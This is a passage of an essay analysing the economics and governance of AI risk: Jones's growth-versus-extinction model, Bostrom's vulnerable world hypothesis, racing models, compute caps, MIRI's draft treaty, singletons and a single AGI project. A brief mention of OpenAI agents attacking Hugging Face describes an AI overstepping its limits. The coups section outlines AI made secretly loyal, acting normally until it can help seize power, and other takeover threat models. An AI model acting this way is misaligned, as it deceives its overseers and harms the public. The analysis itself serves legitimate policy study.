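Economists have also asked how much danger people should accept for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to use AI to speed up growth when each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly people tire of additional consumption.

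In a simple version of the problem, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The risk from another year of AI is then as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their consumption, but they gain 10 per cent, so they should continue. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable to them compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it.

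How long people should use AI depends on their utility function. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, and people should use AI for 40 years. They would face a 33 per cent chance of dying out, and would end up 55 times richer if they survived. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years, after a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start at all in either case.

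Longer life changes the result much more than greater wealth does. In the more cautious case, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 14 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, and people valued those years equally, that limit would rise to 57 per cent. Bostrom notes that Jones also finds a much higher tolerance for risk once AI can lower death rates.

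By the same reasoning, with logarithmic utility and the same value of life, people should be willing to give up about 6 per cent of their consumption permanently to remove a one-off 1 per cent chance of extinction, and about 45 per cent to remove a 10 per cent chance. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find that even unlikely catastrophes justify large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off never developing AI able to replace all human labour.

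Jones's planner can stop using AI whenever the risk is no longer worth taking. If people could not withdraw the technology, they would have to weigh all its later dangers before starting, and should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

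## The case for a worldwide halt or worldwide controls

Jones's planner can stop using AI at any time because nobody else is building it. No real government or company is in that position. If one developer stops, the others can carry on, and a less careful developer may take a risk that a careful one refused. This problem is the basis for step 5, the claim that only central control can secure the wait. Two arguments support this claim, one about what continued invention might make possible and one about how competition affects developers who know their work is dangerous.

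### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care, and humanity cannot un-invent a technology.

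His main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government might have closed every physics department, but the banned physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Police could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but not all of them, and extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

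The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly every illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
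- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily face an existential catastrophe. He sets the threshold this low because people might reasonably accept drastic changes in policing and government to prevent something short of extinction. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue from irreversibility must also show that the damage would be permanent.

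Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What devastates civilisation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A technology that lets the side that strikes first in a nuclear war escape fairly unharmed |
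| Type-2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet |

Easy nukes would be hard to control because a few unusual people would be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If one success could kill billions, as an engineered disease might, even police with a 99.999 per cent chance of stopping each attempt would have only about a 92 per cent chance of stopping them all.

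The race to build superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom notes that competition might force a leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He explores this kind of choice through the first nuclear test. Before the test, scientists at Los Alamos correctly calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. But nuclear scientists could make serious errors, as when they predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the 1954 Castle Bravo test and the actual yield was 15.

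Suppose the earlier calculation had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. With no rival, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait. But they feared that Hitler might build a bomb first and that a 1 per cent risk would not stop him, so they might have gone ahead. The quasi-option value of waiting depends on nobody else taking the irreversible step in the meantime. If a rival will take it anyway, those who wait still face the risk and lose their say over how the step is taken.

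### What Bostrom says about surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, far more effective policing, and strong global governance.

He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and adds that a successful halt would mean permanent stagnation. He does support developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones and giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A halt to advanced AI could be a limited restriction of this kind, as long as it did not itself lead to stagnation.

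Changing motives would help most when only a few states could do the damage, and would do little against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of three orders of magnitude, halving the residual would leave too few attackers in about 10 per cent of cases. With six orders of magnitude, the figure is about 5 per cent.

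For policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch police. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Finnveden and colleagues estimated a much higher cost, $700 trillion, because they assumed a human-level AI watching each person.

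Even perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking one another, so some dangers would also require global governance. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom writes that such a refusal would be "unacceptable" in a world where that technology existed.

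His overall conclusion is also conditional. The hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that reason grows roughly in proportion to the chance that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He mentions, for example, that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government, once captured by a harmful ideology, might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

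The argument also applies only partly to AI. The policing he has in mind would suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. Building more capable AI is not such an act, since large companies do it openly and many people want the results. The hypothesis therefore supports restrictions on AI mainly through its argument that states need to coordinate.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to strengthen their powers if they waited until a black ball appeared. States negotiated for decades during the Cold War and achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone accepted the danger was real. A surveillance system would take years to build, while instructions for a new weapon could spread in days. He suggests that governments might build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, but admits that this could make oppression more likely.

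### Are the remedies worse than the danger?

Remedies for the worst inventions would do harm even if no such inventions exist. Suppose worldwide surveillance does 5 units of harm whether or not the world is vulnerable, and prevents a loss of 100 units if it is. Surveillance is then worthwhile only if the chance that the world is vulnerable is above 5 per cent, or above 10 per cent if surveillance would fail half the time. Bostrom can accept this, because he makes the strength of his argument depend on the same probability. But nobody can estimate that probability well, and the harm of surveillance could itself be permanent.

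Critics also point out that the danger of an invention depends partly on a society's defences. A pathogen that would devastate a country with no vaccines or hospitals might do little harm in one that could quickly protect everybody. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that such a pathogen would not be a black ball in the second country, because a black ball by definition overcomes ordinary defences. This answer preserves the hypothesis, but the dispute is then about whether any technology would defeat every defence except surveillance.

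Some critics argue that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, people should invent as much as possible at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive in time. But a defence protects no one until people have deployed it. If scientists discovered a weapon and its antidote on the same day, but the weapon took one year to build and the antidote took five years to distribute, people would be exposed for four years. The defence also has to work everywhere, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

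The same critics distrust any authority strong enough to carry out the remedies. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and one charged with preventing all future catastrophes could treat every challenge to its rule as a danger to humanity. It might ban harmless inventions that threatened its position, while developing dangerous weapons itself to stay ahead of its subjects. A government with the power to solve a problem may also lack the will to do so. Many states keep farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful, because the small group that benefits votes to keep them. Heavy surveillance might even enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalising people who resent it.

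Defenders reply that this overstates what Bostrom recommends, since he never endorses the Panopticon all things considered. They add that countries could jointly govern one dangerous field without creating a world government, and that unusually strong powers might be needed only for a dangerous period. Critics answer that such powers would be temporary only if somebody could take them back. The critics make a good case against universal surveillance, but a treaty limiting a few hundred data centres would give its inspectors much less power over ordinary people.

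### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen sympathises with both sides. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even under present forms of government. Nielsen thinks most people who work on technology assume a friendly world without defending it as an assumption. He assumed it himself for most of his life, but now doubts that open, aggressive basic research should continue for ever.

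The central question for Nielsen is whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He argues that they could exist even though nature has not stumbled on one, because random events explore only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the laws involved can search directly for a dangerous one. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain covered by a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might start a blaze that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. He has not done the detailed calculations, so the example shows how ignorance could hide a danger, not that Earth has a similar one.

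Nielsen is wary of the Panopticon, but he proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it suppressed catastrophic risks while preserving at least as much liberty and privacy as people have today. He is encouraged that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight or competition, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. But he offers no design, and without one the proposal cannot address the fear that a surveillance system would outlast its safeguards.

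### Why competitors skimp on safety

The hypothesis concerns all future technology. A more specific argument for central control comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

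Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader takes as much care as this allows, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of being safe. If the enmity is half as great, the chance is 40 per cent.

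More teams make the danger worse because the leader's advantage is usually smaller. If each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by a third on average when there are two teams, and by a sixth when there are five. The average chance of disaster is then:

| | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams | 83% | 67% |

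Halving the enmity among five teams reduces the danger about as much as removing three of the teams. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the danger without giving anyone control over the others.

The effect of the number of teams also depends on how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If abilities vary over a range four times as wide, the risk with two hostile teams falls from 67 per cent to 23 per cent, because the leader is usually too far ahead for a careless rival to catch. When each team knows only its own ability and enmity is very low, an additional team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more able and so can take more care. With *e* at 0.1, the risk is about 39 per cent with two teams and 37.5 per cent with three.

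In the model, a single team with no rivals takes full care and faces no risk. This result is the model's strongest support for central control, but it holds only if full care makes AI safe. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, a single project could fail as badly as a race. The model also leaves out what the winner might do with its power. It therefore supports reducing competition, but the case for a halt also requires the claim that no amount of care would yet be enough.

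Companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own training, although no authority required it. But Anthropic's delay was for at least six weeks, while Barnett and Scher think the necessary research might take decades. A company that can survive a six-week delay might not survive a six-year one, so step 5 is much more plausible for a long wait than for a short one.

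### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he sets out his own detailed plan. He thinks the most acute danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy (acting without much human supervision), great generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of these properties or remains under guaranteed human control.

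He would start with two limits on computation. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total to train a model, or run an AI system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. By his rough conversion, the second limit is equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type widely used in early 2025. A cluster that size would reach the training limit in just under four months.

The ban is narrower than his talk of closing the gates to AGI suggests. His detailed rules prohibit outright only systems above the limits. Below them, the requirements depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

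- A developer of a system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training. Before release it would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level, and include an off switch that nobody could remove.
- A developer of a system strong in two would register the training, then submit a safety case and independent audits before release.
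- A system strong in only one might need a safety case before release, depending on its use and risk.

In these rules, "strong" intelligence means matching human experts, so the rules could apply well before superintelligence. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have counted as strong in all three properties, so Aguirre's rule would have applied before OpenAI trained them.

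He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their systems were weak, narrow, passive or safe. Courts could apply much of this before governments had agreed on detailed technical standards.

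### Enforcement through chips

Aguirre's argument relies on the small number of companies that can supply the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments could require security features that prevent a chip from working in a large cluster unless it regularly receives permission from a remote "governor". The chip could also prove roughly where it is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that returns a message within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the sender.

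The United States would first ask companies to stop any training that might exceed the limit, while warning other countries that US training might resume if they did not do the same. It would then require developers to register training above 10²⁵ operations. Next, the United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the limits if better methods made them too loose, or raise them if this was safe and advisable. Aguirre suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising them.

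This would require far less surveillance than the Panopticon. Inspectors would need to know how much computation large clusters performed, but would not need to see the models or data. However, whoever gave the chips permission to run would have great power. By default, that would be the company that sold them. Aguirre mentions that a chip could instead require signatures from several governors, so that no single governor controlled it. He acknowledges that at the national level his scheme resembles nationalising computation, but thinks this is safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

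The chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, defends the delay by arguing that people can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas rushing could destroy everything. Whether almost everyone would still benefit depends on the length of the delay, since at the current death rate about 620 million people would die in ten years and about 2.5 billion in forty. Tool AI could reduce this loss by speeding up medical progress. The chapter notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about one 100,000th as much computation as GPT-4, so systems like it would fall well within the limits.

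### The stricter proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want much lower limits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the systems' goals. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own purposes and kill everyone in the process, leaving no chance to try again. They suggest that nobody should be able to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. States would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, and would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre even in a nuclear-armed country. They hope that during the halt people could find ways to increase human intelligence, so that wiser researchers could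 return to the problem.

This case depends heavily on the belief that catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent might support inspections but think that bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre would be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 puts the idea into legal articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitored training above 10²². It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Owners would have to keep clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the same rough conversion, so a small hidden cluster could not break the main limit quickly. People could keep using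 existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among its first signatories. The demand for public support partly answers Häggström's complaint about consent, but the statement leaves open how to measure that support and whether people in every country would have a say.

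| Proposal | What it would forbid | Means of enforcement | Condition for lifting the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ operations, or running AI above 10²⁰ per second | Chip controls, national regulators and an international agency | International agreement, on evidence such as provable safety guarantees |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Unmonitored ownership of more than eight top chips of 2024, and research into more efficient AI | Monitoring by treaty, and force if necessary | Enough understanding to build superintelligence safely |
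| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and dangerous research | Tracking of chips and verification of their use | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |

None of these proposals sets an end date for the ban. This makes sense if safety depends on discoveries nobody can schedule, but it gives whoever judges the evidence great influence over how long the ban lasts. Provable guarantees would be the clearest test, but they might be unattainable, since Aguirre himself says engineers can currently prove such properties only for quite short programs.

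Governments have so far shown little interest in such limits. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not forbid them, and Aguirre notes that the government has since rescinded the order. He also criticises the European Union's AI Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. Another proposal he describes, *A Narrow Path*, would send all frontier development through one international body. He would support it too, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own proposal.

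### How far would the controls have to reach?

Limits on computation become less effective as developers learn to achieve the same performance with less of it. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, regulators would have to cut his limit tenfold about every two and a half years to keep the same capability out of reach. Under MIRI's treaty, five years of such progress would cut the time 16 chips need to train a given model from two years to about a week.

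This explains why the stricter proposals restrict research as well as hardware. Restrictions on research are harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a large building, but an improved training method may exist only in a researcher's notes. A state that suspected a rival of hiding such work would have to demand wider access or accept the uncertainty. If a few ordinary computers could eventually build dangerous AI, the problem would resemble the easy nukes scenario, and monitoring a few chip companies would no longer be enough.

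Because advanced AI currently requires large computing clusters, governments have an alternative to a world authority. Aguirre notes that sovereign states could enforce common rules themselves, as they do under many treaties. The United States and China would both have to take part, and the countries that control chip production would have to deny advanced chips to any state that refused. Such a coalition would still be centralised control, because a few governments would decide for everyone else. But its members could withdraw and check one another, which would not be possible under a single world government.

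## Whether central control could later be undone

Step 6 of the argument for central control is that those who hold the control can later lift it, and will. A treaty can give them the ability, but whether they would use it depends on what they would lose by giving up their power and on whether anyone could make them. The members of a coalition could keep a right to withdraw for decades without using it, and people in other countries would have no such right.

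In the worked example, waiting stops being better than deploying now once *r*, the chance that nobody ever lifts the control, exceeds about 11 per cent. The threshold is lower if living under the control would itself be a grave loss. A control that looks temporary can still carry a risk of that size. If a government has a 20 per cent chance each year of lifting a ban it no longer needs, the ban has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting more than ten years longer than needed. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, that figure rises to about 60 per cent.

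The example leaves out the fact that if a ban ended thirty years late, people would still get most of the technology's future benefits. It also leaves out the chance that going ahead could end in permanent rule by one company or one government. If that chance were 5 per cent, the risk of permanent rule under central control would count against central control only to the extent that it exceeded 5 per cent.

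The authority could also lift the ban too soon. Let *u* be the chance that it allows the technology even though the evidence shows harm. The technology is harmful one time in ten and then causes a loss of 100, so this mistake reduces the value of waiting by 10*u*, while the risk of permanence reduces it by 9*r*. Waiting is better than deploying now only if

9*r* + 10*u* < 1.

A ban that no evidence could end would fail this test, and so would a ban that companies could easily lobby away.

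### Singletons and world government

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the most complete form of central control a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

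Bostrom thinks a singleton could have great benefits. It could solve problems that separate states cannot, such as arms races. It could also restrain a kind of evolution in which those who compete hardest displace everyone else and the things people value disappear if they bring no competitive advantage. It could allow many different societies to exist within fixed limits, so it would not have to manage everyone's lives.

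A singleton's power to prevent threats to its supremacy would also let it defeat any campaign to abolish it. A good singleton might have a constitution that let people vote to restore separate states, but if a bad one ignored such a vote, no foreign power could intervene. Most proposals for halting AI would create something much weaker, such as an inspection agency with no army, which its members could disband. Such an agency would come closer to a singleton if it gained enough force to stop a member from leaving.

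The absence of foreign powers matters because visibly richer neighbours can weaken a tyranny, as Bryan Caplan argued about the Soviet Union. In a 2005 Econlib post, he remarked that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

Caplan's finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He repeated the figure in Econlib (2008). He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but anyone who accepted them would think that a world government added almost 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting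 tyranny, more than twice the increase allowed in the worked example.

Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes may create a greater danger, and he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows the value of moderation and inaction. That history is a good reason to distrust drastic political remedies, but it is a weaker guide to a danger that might leave no survivors, because the countries that avoided revolution could study their problems and try again.

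The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who favours globalisation, makes a related objection in an essay for the Cato Institute, where he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving somewhere else. People could still move abroad to escape a national AI regulator, but a worldwide ban on advanced AI would remove that option for anyone who wanted to develop or use it. The ban would not affect their other freedoms.

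### Taking power with few supporters

Control over AI could become permanent without a world government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a country. They would need far fewer supporters than earlier plotters did, because AI could replace soldiers and officials.

Davidson and colleagues see three main sources of danger. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helped build the systems could make them secretly loyal to himself, so that they behaved normally until they had a chance to help him take power. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons far better than anyone who might resist.

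An agency that only halted AI development would gain none of these tools, but a single project that built advanced AI while forbidding everyone else to do so would have exclusive access to them by design. Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules against using AI for a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so their work shows how one might happen but doesn't reliably estimate how likely one is.

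Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. Its paper *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. A government that set up a project to get through a few dangerous years might then no longer be able to give it orders.

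### The case for and against a single project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines whether such a project should replace the competing companies in the United States and allied countries.

One advantage of a single centralised project is that it would have no Western competitor to make it hurry. By combining the companies' computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China, which it could use to slow down when the work became most dangerous. Thieves would have fewer security systems to break into, and the government could provide stronger protection. Oversight might be easier too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that one project could apply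 the same safety thresholds to all its work without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these advantages are as large as they look. Competing companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could reduce the pressure to cut corners. China might respond with a centralised project of its own, in which case the American lead might not grow. It might also be politically hard to pause a project created to beat China once it was ahead. A centralised project would be a more valuable target for spies, and if it grew large enough, it could have as many people and buildings to protect as several smaller projects.

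Their main concern is the power such a project would have. Employees of rival companies have the skill to recognise a competitor's wrongdoing and an interest in exposing it. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell their best systems, which spreads the power of AI more widely. A single project would remove both checks. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to supervise it.

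Rules could replace some of these checks. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But the project or the government could later drop those rules. A monopoly may lose very little by restricting access, because its customers have no competitor to turn to. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though Hadshar and Davidson stress how uncertain they are. They also helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent evidence.

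Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose a single project would reduce that risk by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent should reject the project, because it would remove only 2 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should accept the project, because it would remove 10.

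*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more directly against a national project. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for one, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this assumption makes the project extremely dangerous. A rival who expected this advantage would have reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The advantage would also require very rapid progress, since other countries could otherwise keep up, and rapid progress would make the AI harder to control. And people with a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower Congress and the courts.

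Anyone who wants the project to be temporary faces a dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the country has a strong reason to start the project but little assurance that anyone could close it. If it would not, courts and voters might be able to close the project, but the country has less reason to start it. The dilemma is less severe if AI gives the country a military lead but its government still depends on large numbers of soldiers and officials.

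Katzke and Futerman conclude that rival states would do better to hold back together. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs that fit their description are 2 for that state and 0 for the other, although their printed table swaps these two. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to one in two. Both states would therefore depend more on reliable inspections if cheating offered a larger gain.

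Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores another option, in which several governments build AGI together. If each government had a veto over how the project used its AI, no single leader could easily turn the AI against the others. But if each also had a veto over closing the project, it would continue unless every member wanted it to end.

### Would safeguards restrain the people in charge?

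Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to make a single US project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how well each safeguard would restrain the project's leaders as well as its AI.

| Safeguard | How it would restrain the AI | Would it restrain the leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent channels | Staff could report dangerous capabilities quickly | Partly, if reports also went to people outside the project |
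| Pause rules | Any technical employee could stop a training run | Briefly, since longer pauses need senior approval |
| A board with legal powers | It could refuse to allow unsafe training or internal use | Over what they build, but not over how they use it |
| Auditors and risk monitors | They would test safety methods and estimate the danger | Yes, if the leaders could not dismiss them |
| A crisis planning division | It would prepare for theft, threats of war or a coup | Probably not if the leaders organised the coup |
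| Research on verification | It would help countries to check limits on AI | Yes, if outsiders could carry out the checks |
| Limits on automated research | They would keep AI from speeding up research too much | Slightly, by slowing the growth of their advantage |

The board would have the strongest powers. Congress would authorise it to approve or reject important steps, and the technical teams would have to present evidence of safety before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it wider permissions. Approval would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling appointments on two American nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. On one, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party.

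But the board would judge only technical safety. An AI system that obeyed the president perfectly could pass every test and then help the president ignore an election. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority so that the board does not become too powerful itself. She says the wider risk of concentrated power deserves serious attention but is beyond the scope of her paper.

An inspector general, an official who investigates a government body from within, could look for abuses of power as well as unsafe AI. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Similarly, the plan for responding to an internal coup might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which could stop a group of engineers but might not stop the president, who commands the military.

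The safeguards most likely to restrain the leaders are those that give outsiders control over something the project needs. For example, Congress could fund the project only one year at a time, or another body could control part of the computing power. Even these safeguards would work only until the AI enabled the leaders to manage without the outsiders, so the outsiders would have to act early.

### What happened to earlier restrictions

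In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer. Their letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

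The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. It ended easily because the scientists observing it wanted to get on with their experiments, and because those who proposed it had asked for an early review. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Paul Berg wrote that most of the researchers had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, and that commercial interests would make such an agreement harder to reach later. The case shows that a voluntary pause can end on time, but it is weaker evidence that an AI authority would lift its restrictions, because its officials might lose their jobs and power if it did.

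Restrictions on nuclear power lasted longer. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose permanently of the most radioactive waste. The United States never opened a permanent site for such waste from power plants, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin adopted a similar law in 1983 but repealed it in 2016 without waiting for a disposal site. In 1980 Swedish voters supported phasing out nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors by 2010, when parliament voted to allow replacements.

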